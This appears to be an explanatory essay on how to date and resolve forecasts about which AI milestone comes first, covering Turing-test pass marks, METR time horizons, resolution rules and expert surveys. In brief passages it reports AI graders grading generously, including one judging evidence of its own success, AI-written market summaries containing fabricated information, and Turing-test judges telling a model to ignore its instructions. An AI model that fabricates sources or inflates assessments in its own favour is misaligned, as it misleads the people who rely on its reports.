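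Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought only the Atari game was left. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT, but one model has to meet every requirement of the question. A single model from late 2026 could very likely pass all three tests, if anyone ran them under the stated conditions.

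The question appears to be still open in December 2026, though AI has beaten games that look much harder. In September, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a dungeon game known for its difficulty, on its third attempt (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). In October, *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had finished Minecraft in just over a day, for about $520.

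Neither the NetHack result nor the Minecraft result would count even if the game were *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the Atari test requires a system to learn from moving images. The NetHack agent played through a text terminal and could consult the game's source code, and the Minecraft agents wrote 2,783 small programs. So the delay might reflect neglect or a real weakness, and nobody can tell which until somebody attempts the test under its rules and publishes the result.

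The order of events already depends on whether the criteria are read literally. On a literal reading, a prediction that weakly general AI would arrive before AI settled a Millennium Prize problem is wrong, because the Navier–Stokes proof came first, in September 2026. Someone who thinks the other three tests capture the idea would say the prediction came true by a wide margin.

The Turing test is also hard to resolve on its own. A Metaculus question about the gap between the "silver" test and AGI had a median of 1.3 years from 41 forecasters, but the gap can't be measured until somebody rules that a system has passed the test. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and stood at 60%, but was still unresolved after it closed.

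### A disputed starting figure

A resolver can apply the rules correctly to the final number and still have the wrong starting number. At the end of 2024, in a survey organised by a group called Sage, Cotra forecast the leading AI companies' revenue for December 2025, multiplied by 12 to give a yearly rate. As she recounts on Planned Obsolescence, Sage supplied a 2024 figure of about $4.5 billion. She predicted $17 billion, and the answer was $30.5 billion. A friend who looked into it put the 2024 figure at about $6.4 billion.

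Cotra made her forecast by multiplying the starting figure by about 3.8, the growth she expected. Multiplying the higher starting figure by the same factor gives $24 billion, which would make her forecast moderately wrong rather than badly wrong.

The difference could change how an order claim resolves. Suppose someone had bet that AI revenue would grow fivefold before 2026. The companies easily passed the $22.5 billion threshold implied by a $4.5 billion baseline, but just missed the $32 billion threshold implied by a $6.4 billion baseline. The writer can avoid this problem by stating the threshold in dollars.

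### The letter and the intent

When a question's written terms conflict with its obvious purpose, resolvers have to choose between them. Kalshi had a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's Supreme Leader. Many traders took this to include his death, but the fine print treated death differently. *One Final(?) Look At Iran Prediction Markets* criticises the company for promoting the market on a morning when he was already fairly likely to be dead. Kalshi later refunded its fees.

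Metaculus follows the text wherever it can, for fairness. If two people read the terms carefully and understand them differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. A resolver who departs from the text likewise gives undeserved poor scores to those who relied on it. The text is also the only version of the question that every forecaster has seen, and a resolver's view of what was intended can be biased towards the answer they wanted.

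The case for resolving questions by their intent is that people ask them to learn something. A forecast of whether the Department of Defense would confirm a missile launch does little to help someone worried about missiles. Careful drafting can make this worse, because each added condition is another way for the answer to differ from the headline. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains from a reader's perspective that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

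A common compromise is to resolve a question by its wording, and to consider the intent only when the wording is ambiguous. Forecasters also disagree about what is clear, but Metaculus does something close to this. It would read "Will a nuclear detonation occur in a Japanese City by 2030?" as a question about the next detonation, although the literal answer has been yes since 1945.

Judging a claim by its exact wording has an additional advantage when the claim is about order, because being generous about one milestone means being harsh about the other. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI probably wouldn't write a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science that year. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. In her review on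 Planned Obsolescence, she called the prediction ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit". If the claim had been that AI would solve the hardest problem at the Olympiad before it wrote such a paper, it would be true as worded, since AI solved the problem in July and may not have written the paper yet. Whether it was true in spirit would depend on which of that summer's theorems was good enough and when its proof appeared.

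A resolver who wants to follow the intent should therefore do so for both milestones or for neither.

### AI models that grade forecasts about AI

Cotra graded that prediction and nine others with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Sol also compiled the table of theorems. AI help is useful because grading takes time and a model can search far more announcements than one person would read. FutureSearch's expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance.

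The two models disagreed about whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol thought it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but recorded the result as unclear. Fable also thought at first that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph of instructions. When Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

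Fable graded more generously in both cases. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but a forecaster who had used only Fable would have dated both milestones earlier. A judgment that "it probably happened" also can't settle a claim about order, because an undocumented party has no date.

Fable had a stake in a third item, whether AI could play a video game as well as a ten-year-old, because the evidence included Fable's own victory in Pokémon FireRed. That result wasn't in doubt, but if a claim is about which of two companies' systems reaches a capability first, neither company's model should be the only grader.

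Graders can also repeat invented evidence. Columbia Journalism Review found fabricated information in the AI-written summaries that Polymarket shows beside its markets. Polymarket labels the summaries as having no role in resolution, but a grader that searches the web could find one and treat it as a source. Cotra's method partly guards against this because she asked for examples and overruled the models when the examples were poor. It works less well when the person checking the models also made the forecasts.

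### When only one milestone is late

A slow resolver does little harm to an ordinary forecast with a distant deadline. But when a forecast is about the order of two milestones, a delay in dating only one of them can reverse the answer. Suppose a forecast says that X will not precede Y by more than 24 months, and Y follows X by 23. If a panel takes four months to rule on Y, and Y is dated from that ruling while X is dated from the event, the recorded gap is 27 months and the forecast is wrongly judged false.

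| How the resolver dates the milestones | X | Y | Gap | The claim is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by the event | 1 March 2028 | 1 February 2030 | 23 months | true |
| X by the event, Y by the panel's ruling | 1 March 2028 | 1 June 2030 | 27 months | false |
| Both by the panel's ruling | 1 July 2028 | 1 June 2030 | 23 months | true |

Equal delays in verifying two milestones don't change their recorded order, but equal delays are hard to arrange because some milestones take longer to verify than others. Lean can check a proof within hours, while inspecting a factory might take months.

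It is safer to date both milestones by when they happened. Metaculus uses the event date for questions about when something will happen, even if the evidence becomes conclusive only later. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, because the official resolution comes after a delay that depends on the dispute process.

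Backdating doesn't correct for a strict resolver. If the resolver rejects the first two systems that seem to reach Y and accepts a third a year later, the arrival date under the rules is a year later. This claim is more likely to fail if the resolver is strict about Y, and more likely to succeed if the resolver is strict about X. Having the same resolver judge both milestones reduces the imbalance, but not if X has a numerical threshold and Y depends on judgement, because the resolver can then be strict only about Y.

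## What counts as success at a task, and on what date

Even when a test has a numerical score, the date a capability arrives depends on the questions, time limit, permitted help and pass mark the test's designer chose. Each choice can move that date by months or years. In one experiment on the Turing test, the same model passed or failed depending on its prompt.

### One model, two verdicts

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party version of the test that Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

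Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one of two prompts in a Turing test. The plain prompt told it to convince the judge that it was human and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. With the plain prompt, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

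Whether a score of 36% is a failure depends on the pass mark. Turing predicted in 1950 that the average judge would one day have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying a machine after five minutes. Judges were right 64% of the time about the system given the plain prompt, so that system met his standard. Jones and Bergen instead counted a system as passing if its score wasn't significantly below 50%.

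| Pass mark | GPT-4.5, plain prompt | GPT-4.5, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judges are right at most 70% of the time | pass (64%) | pass (27%) |
| Not significantly below 50%, Prolific participants | pass (42%) | pass (76%) |
| Not significantly below 50%, students | fail (28%) | pass (69%) |
| Significantly above 50% in both groups | fail | pass |

"Not significantly below 50%" is also easier to meet in a small experiment. Among the Prolific participants, the plain prompt won 32 of 76 games, and 76 games are too few to rule out bad luck at that win rate. The same win rate over about 110 games would have been significantly below 50%.

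Many forecasts use a harder test. In October 2025, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, 49 months after Jones and Bergen posted their result. Forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass a related test before 2030. In that test, which is the subject of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, judges interview each candidate for two hours.

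It isn't clear how much harder a long test would be. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a replication in which models could still pass as human in 15-minute conversations. Jones and Bergen also found that judges who knew more about language models weren't consistently better at spotting them, which suggests that the "informed" requirement may add less difficulty than it seems to. The "adversarial" requirement probably adds more. The most accurate judges said something bizarre to see how their partner would react, or tried tricks such as telling it to ignore its instructions, but few judges did either, and judges made small talk in 61% of games.

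In the forecast "an AI will pass the Turing test before robots can run a chip factory", the first event may have happened in March 2025 or may still be to come, depending on what counts as passing.

### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that applies to many tasks at once. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a task takes a skilled person, not by how long the model takes.

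The current version of the measure covers 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable times, so an expert's figure stands in, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

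p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit finds two numbers for each model. One is h, the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The other is the slope β, which determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With a slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those are roughly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A journalist could fairly write a headline saying that the model "can do 12-hour tasks" or "can do one-hour tasks".

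Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a very wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the lengths of many of those were estimated. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be about 24 hours. But in May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the old tasks could no longer settle her forecast.

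METR has since extended the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who wrote a forecast about "METR's time horizon" in 2025 now has to decide which set of tasks they meant.

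The choice of curve affects a model's measured horizon even when the tasks and results are the same. METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The failures on short tasks had made the curve too shallow, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. So if a milestone is a ten-hour horizon, a model could miss it by failing fewer short tasks.

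The 80% figure is even less settled. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double it for recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% figures are too high by a factor of about ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower reliability more than the easy ones raise it.

How far an error in a horizon shifts the forecast date depends on how fast horizons grow. Newsroom America reports that they have recently doubled every four months. At that rate, an error by a factor of k moves the date by 4 × log₂ k months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, which would move the date of any given horizon by about five months. The doubling time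 was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

A constant error like that would move two milestones on METR's scale by the same amount without changing the gap between them, but it would affect the gap between a METR milestone and one about robots.

Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard steps. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are little harder than tasks that take two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

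### When the threshold reverses the order

Suppose X and Y are two tasks, and AI systems reach 50% and then 80% success at them on these dates:

| | X | Y | Signed gap | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | month 0 | month 6 | 6 months | X |
| 80% success | month 18 | month 12 | −6 months | Y |

The forecast "X will not precede Y by more than three months" is false at the 50% threshold and true at 80%. If success on each task rises steadily between the dates it reaches those thresholds, both tasks reach 65% in month 9. People who read the evidence correctly can therefore still disagree about whether the forecast came true if they use different thresholds. This could happen if X is a task like driving, where a system soon copes with ordinary conditions but takes years to deal with rare ones, and Y is a task that systems do reliably soon after they can do it at all.

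Something similar happened on METR's scale in the summer of 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, however, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shared the record of 20 minutes. xAI had therefore overtaken OpenAI at the 50% threshold but not at the 80% threshold. GPT-5 then took the lead at both in August.

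The formula shows how this can happen. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes.

However, that reversal may come from how METR fits its curves. METR compared fitting methods by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and the best one gave every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better than separate ones. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the same model leads at every threshold. So o3's lead at 80% could be partly due to noise in the slopes. A shared slope doesn't help with claims about two different kinds of task, because METR's curve can't relate success at coding to success at running a factory.

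Choosing a high threshold for both milestones is sometimes impractical. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time, a tester needs 14 successes in a row. To be equally confident that it succeeds more than 99% of the time, the tester needs 299, which is feasible for folding towels but not for month-long research projects. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks. A writer can at least check which milestone comes first at two thresholds before publishing the claim and, if the answers differ, name the threshold in the headline.

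### What the model may use

The model's answer also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, number of attempts and computing budget testers use to draw out a capability.

Extra attempts help less than they would if each attempt were independent. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts could therefore raise its success rate to about 67% at most, whereas six independent attempts with a 50% chance each would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Extra attempts help more when results vary by chance from one try to the next, as they do with pictures, and only if someone can recognise the good one.

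Taking away a model's written reasoning has a much larger effect. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes when it had to answer without writing out any steps. The older GPT-5, with reasoning and tools, had a horizon of over two hours on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks are different, so the ratio isn't exact, but a milestone that just says "an AI can do an hour's work" doesn't specify whether the AI may write out its reasoning.

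Time and cost need limits too. In METR's original tests, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people failed if they did not finish within eight hours, while models had no time limit and a generous allowance of text. That is reasonable for finding out what models can do at all, but a budget makes more sense for a claim about when they will replace people. Ren and Khoja (2025) set one in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, where they forecast that by the end of 2029 AI will be able to write a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper.

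Their forecast also rules out "detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics research". The Riemann hypothesis is a number theory problem, and its proof would surely be good enough for the *Annals*, but Alpöge guided the search, so the proof probably doesn't count.

Human help is also a matter of degree. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a program for training AI run faster, each randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Both models would meet a milestone that requires that level and allows eight hours of human help, but only Fable 5 would meet it if the limit were five hours. A resolver can't tell from "with little human help" which limit was intended.

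The prompt can help a model succeed. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, being judged human 73% of the time, with a persona that Jones and Bergen picked after trying five prompts on seven models. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can seem human but may be less able to work out what it takes to seem human. A milestone about an AI that deceives people on its own initiative would need to be tested with a plain prompt that gives the model no persona.

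### Leaked questions

Sarma and colleagues report evidence that questions from widely used tests have ended up in training data. They recommend using questions that stay secret, change every month or are generated by a program on the day of the test.

METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so it could re-estimate horizons without the public ones. This made little difference for most models, but Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the fall came from a few public research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at this sort of task. It also thinks a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

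Ren and Khoja gave a 90% chance that AI agents would complete software tasks of eight hours or more, at a 50% success rate, by the end of March 2027. Opus 4.6 met that standard 13 months early only if the public tasks count. This choice can matter even if nobody cheated, so a writer who uses a test with public and private parts should say which score counts before either exists.

### Would anyone accept the work?

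Automated tests grade code quickly and impartially, but the people who maintain software also care whether a change is readable and follows their conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes they reviewed, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems.

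If that rate held, a system that passed the tests on 70% of problems would have an acceptable solution for 35%. It couldn't reach 70% by passing more tests, because even a perfect test score would only give 50%. The maintainers would have to start rejecting less of what passes, which is a separate kind of progress with its own timing. (They reject some human work too, so a fair milestone would compare the two rates.)

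Stricter grading lowers scores elsewhere as well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. That same autumn, AI was proving famous theorems, where a computer can check the answer.

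In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of 80% horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. The METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 takes 20 months to cover, so a capability could reach an 80% milestone on a benchmark 20 months before reaching it at work. The gap would be longer if horizons at work grow more slowly, as Naam believes.

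His comparison is rough, because he inferred the METR figures from another index and the companies define their tasks differently. But it shows that if X is a benchmark result and Y is a job done to an employer's satisfaction, X would come well before Y even if both capabilities were improving together.

### Five dates for one system

Once everyone agrees that a system succeeded, there are still at least five dates to choose from.

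| Date | Who knows it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Built | the developer | outsiders have to trust the developer's records |
| Tested | the tester | a capability may go untested for months |
| Announced | everyone | the company picks the day |
| Released | everyone | safety checks or business plans can delay it |
| Independently confirmed | everyone, once the tester publishes | testers have queues and may skip a system |

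A model's release can come before or after the result that counts as success. GPT-4.5 was already on sale when Jones and Bergen gave it the Turing test, while OpenAI announced its 2025 Olympiad result months before it planned to release the model.

In a more recent case, METR (2026) dated its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, but they became public on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the finished model. An equally capable system released by a competitor in October would have been first by release date but second by test date. A forecast that requires an "independent" evaluation also needs to define that term. METR wrote its summary under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

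Confirmation dates can put two systems in the wrong order. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, six days before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. METR published a horizon for Opus 4.5 on 19 December but didn't publish one for Gemini 3 Pro until 3 February. The update log on METR's page reflects METR's workload as much as AI progress, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had no horizon when METR last updated the page.

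Even a careful writer can use inconsistent rules for dating achievements within one list. Ren and Khoja let an unreleased system count for their forecast about generating a full-length film, "as long as it's confirmed to exist", while their forecast that AI will outperform most mathematicians requires "publicly available" tools. Each rule makes sense alone, but an order claim based on both forecasts would compare films made by unreleased systems with mathematics done by public ones. This would favor film by however long companies hold models back.

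The date of the first successful test is probably the best choice for most claims about order, provided that evidence of the success becomes public within a fixed period. The order then doesn't depend on release schedules, and outsiders don't have to trust a company about when it finished building something. The release date is easier to check and suits claims about effects on the public.

### Between the last failure and the first success

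Testers check systems only at intervals, so they can date a capability's arrival only to the period between a test that a system failed and a later one that a system passed. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. If the figures are right, public models reached eight hours at some point between the two releases.

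A resolver could use the midpoint between the last failure and the first pass, but most will use the date of the first pass, which is late by half the time between tests on average. This distorts the order when testers check one milestone more often than the other. If they check X every month and Y once a year, the recorded date for X is late by about two weeks on average, and the date for Y by six months. X will then seem to lead by five and a half months more than it does.

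The last failure is less reliable than the first success, because a failed test may mean only that nobody had found the right prompt. Suppose testers in March 2025 had used only the plain prompt with GPT-4.5, and somebody thought of the persona a year later. The same model that had "failed" would now pass, so the capability's arrival date would move a year earlier. If Y had arrived in the meantime, the order would reverse, perhaps after the forecast had resolved.

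Changes in measurement can move dates in either direction. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of nine minutes on METR's original tasks, but only four minutes on the enlarged set that METR introduced in January 2026. It would therefore have met an eight-minute milestone on the old tasks, while on the new ones Claude 3 Opus still hadn't met it in March 2024. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, from 196 days on the old tasks to 197 on the new ones, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

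A forecast therefore needs a rule for later discoveries that an older system could already do the task. Accepting them indefinitely gives the most accurate history, but then no result is final. Ignoring them makes the arrival date depend on how skilled the early testers were. A sensible compromise is to let new tests of old systems change a date for a fixed period, such as six months after the first recorded success, and to use the same period for both milestones. The forecast should also name the version of any test it uses, so that a statistical correction in 2029 doesn't reopen a result from 2027.

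### How large the margin has to be

These errors set a lower limit on N. Suppose the recorded date of X can be wrong by up to d(X) months, and that of Y by up to d(Y). The recorded gap can then differ from the true gap by up to d(X) + d(Y). If the resolver declares "X will not precede Y by more than N months" false, the recorded gap was more than N, so

true gap > N − (d(X) + d(Y)).

When N is larger than d(X) + d(Y), the right-hand side is positive, so a verdict of "false" guarantees that X came first. When N is smaller, the claim could fail even if the two capabilities arrived on the same day or in the opposite order. So N should exceed the combined uncertainty of the two dates.

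Suppose X is a threshold on METR's scale, with a date that could be off by five months in either direction, and Y is success in a yearly contest, which can record a capability up to 12 months late. The combined uncertainty is 17 months. If the claim allows a margin of 12 months, its failure might be due only to the contest's schedule. A failed claim with a 24-month margin means that X came more than seven months before Y.

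Adding the two errors assumes the worst case, which is right when an error has a hard limit, like the wait for a yearly contest. For random, unrelated errors, adding is too cautious. If the two dates have standard deviations of three and four months, the gap between them has a standard deviation of five months (the square root of 9 + 16). With a margin of ten months, two simultaneous arrivals would then have only about a 2% chance of producing a "false".

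The rule makes a failed claim informative, but verdicts can still be wrong. If N is 24 and X truly leads by 22 months, a small error in either date can change the verdict. A margin also can't make up for a vague milestone. The two versions of the Turing test are about four years apart, and a claim with N wide enough to cover that gap could hardly fail, so the writer has to pick one version.

A large N also makes the forecast slower to settle and more likely to come true whatever happens. If people disagree about a lead of a year, shrinking the errors is better than widening the margin. Testing Y every three months instead of once a year would cut the combined uncertainty in the example from 17 months to eight, so a 12-month margin would be large enough.

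## What expert surveys show about predicted order

The longest-running series of surveys about AI milestones comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her collaborators. Their first survey listed 32 milestones, so its answers imply an order for up to 496 pairs.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of authors from two leading machine learning conferences, which got 352 replies (a 21% response rate). *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a second survey, which kept almost all of the questions and got about 740 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of authors from six conferences and journals, which got 2,778 replies (15%) and extended the list of tasks to 39. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers,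 but too many of its questions were worded differently for a direct comparison.

In all three of Grace's surveys, respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible even if no lab has done it. Half of the respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

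The two formats should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 experts predicted human-level AI in 17 years when asked in the first format and in 34 years when asked in the second.

### Every task before every job

The surveys defined human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and at lower cost than people. In 2023, both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

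| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents expect full automation of occupations about 70 to 100 years after high-level machine intelligence. But if an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

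The 2023 survey answers about tasks and occupations seem inconsistent, even allowing for the fact that subtracting one median from another can mislead. If one event never comes after another in any scenario, its median can't be later either, and averaging many people's curves doesn't change that. Respondents gave a 50% chance that every task would be automatable by 2047. For full automation, when every occupation is automatable, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. The chance that every occupation becomes automatable no later than every task is then at most 1 + 0.15 − 0.50, or 65%, while the definitions seem to require 100%.

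Different random groups answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the answers of random groups of 1,714 and 774 people shouldn't differ by 69 years. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, though they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". For this to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think a major disruption at least 70% likely, because even a 30% chance of undisturbed science would imply a 15% chance of full automation by 2047. That seems too pessimistic for a group that mostly expected good outcomes from AI.

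The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction not to consider adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full automation as requiring "economic deployment", which the question ruled out.

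The two answers contradict each other if "task" and "occupation" have their ordinary meanings. Most likely, many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. A forecast based on these medians, that machines will master every task 69 years before every job, would mostly reflect how the questions were worded.

### The order that respondents expected

The individual milestones are more concrete. The table below gives the 2016 paper's median waits for some of them, along with their arrival dates. Most of the arrival dates come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

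| Milestone | Expected wait in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 3 years | not by 2023, though few had tried |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | 2019 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.6 years | not by 2023, and robots still had trouble in 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 6 years | disputed |
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 6.2 years | 2022, disputed |
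| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 years | 2021, disputed |
| Write a good high school history essay | 9.6 years | 2023, disputed |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 10 years | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in computer games | 10.2 years | 2022 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 years | 2026, on a generous reading |

The clearest reversal of the predicted order involves folding laundry and proving theorems. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry about 38 years before AI could routinely prove publishable theorems. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, while robots still struggled to fold laundry. But the theorem milestone also requires AI to work autonomously and think of the theorems itself, so a strict resolver might say that neither milestone has been reached.

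The 2023 respondents made a similar mistake. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27. The Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey. It may not count either, because the survey question required a solution "without more input from humans" and mathematicians directed the agents.

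A fairer test pairs every milestone that had arrived by 2023, according to Alexander's tables, with every one that hadn't. The median forecasts in the 2016 survey put 115 pairs in the right order and 59 in the wrong order, and tied on 57. For the 2022 survey, excluding three milestones that AI had reached before it began, the figures are 65, 41 and 32. Respondents therefore got 66% and 61% of the untied pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a small advantage, and the pairs are far from independent because language models account for most of the arrivals.

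Alexander calls the 2022 result "truly abysmal" and puts the correlation between expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. Respondents expected AI to succeed at poker in 2027, although an AI had already beaten top professionals in 2019. Their median forecast for Angry Birds, an unsolved game, was 2024, three years earlier than for poker.

His explanation is that a predicted date mostly reflects how hard a task sounds. In both years, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones much further off. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved only three years later. Such dates can still roughly rank the tasks by difficulty, even if every date is wrong.

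The ranking also depends on how someone summarises the answers. The 2016 paper combines both question formats and puts speech transcription (7.8 years) ahead of a good history essay (9.6). Alexander uses medians from only the people who were asked to name years, which put the essay (7 years) ahead of transcription (10). The paper's figure for the essay works out to 2026, while Alexander's works out to 2023, which he was amazed to find "exactly right".

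### Marking the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to score the 2016 survey answers in February 2023. He counted a milestone as feasible if an AI company had publicly reached it, which he acknowledges is stricter than the survey's definition. By that test, 10 of the 32 milestones were feasible, close to the nine or so that respondents expected, and their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

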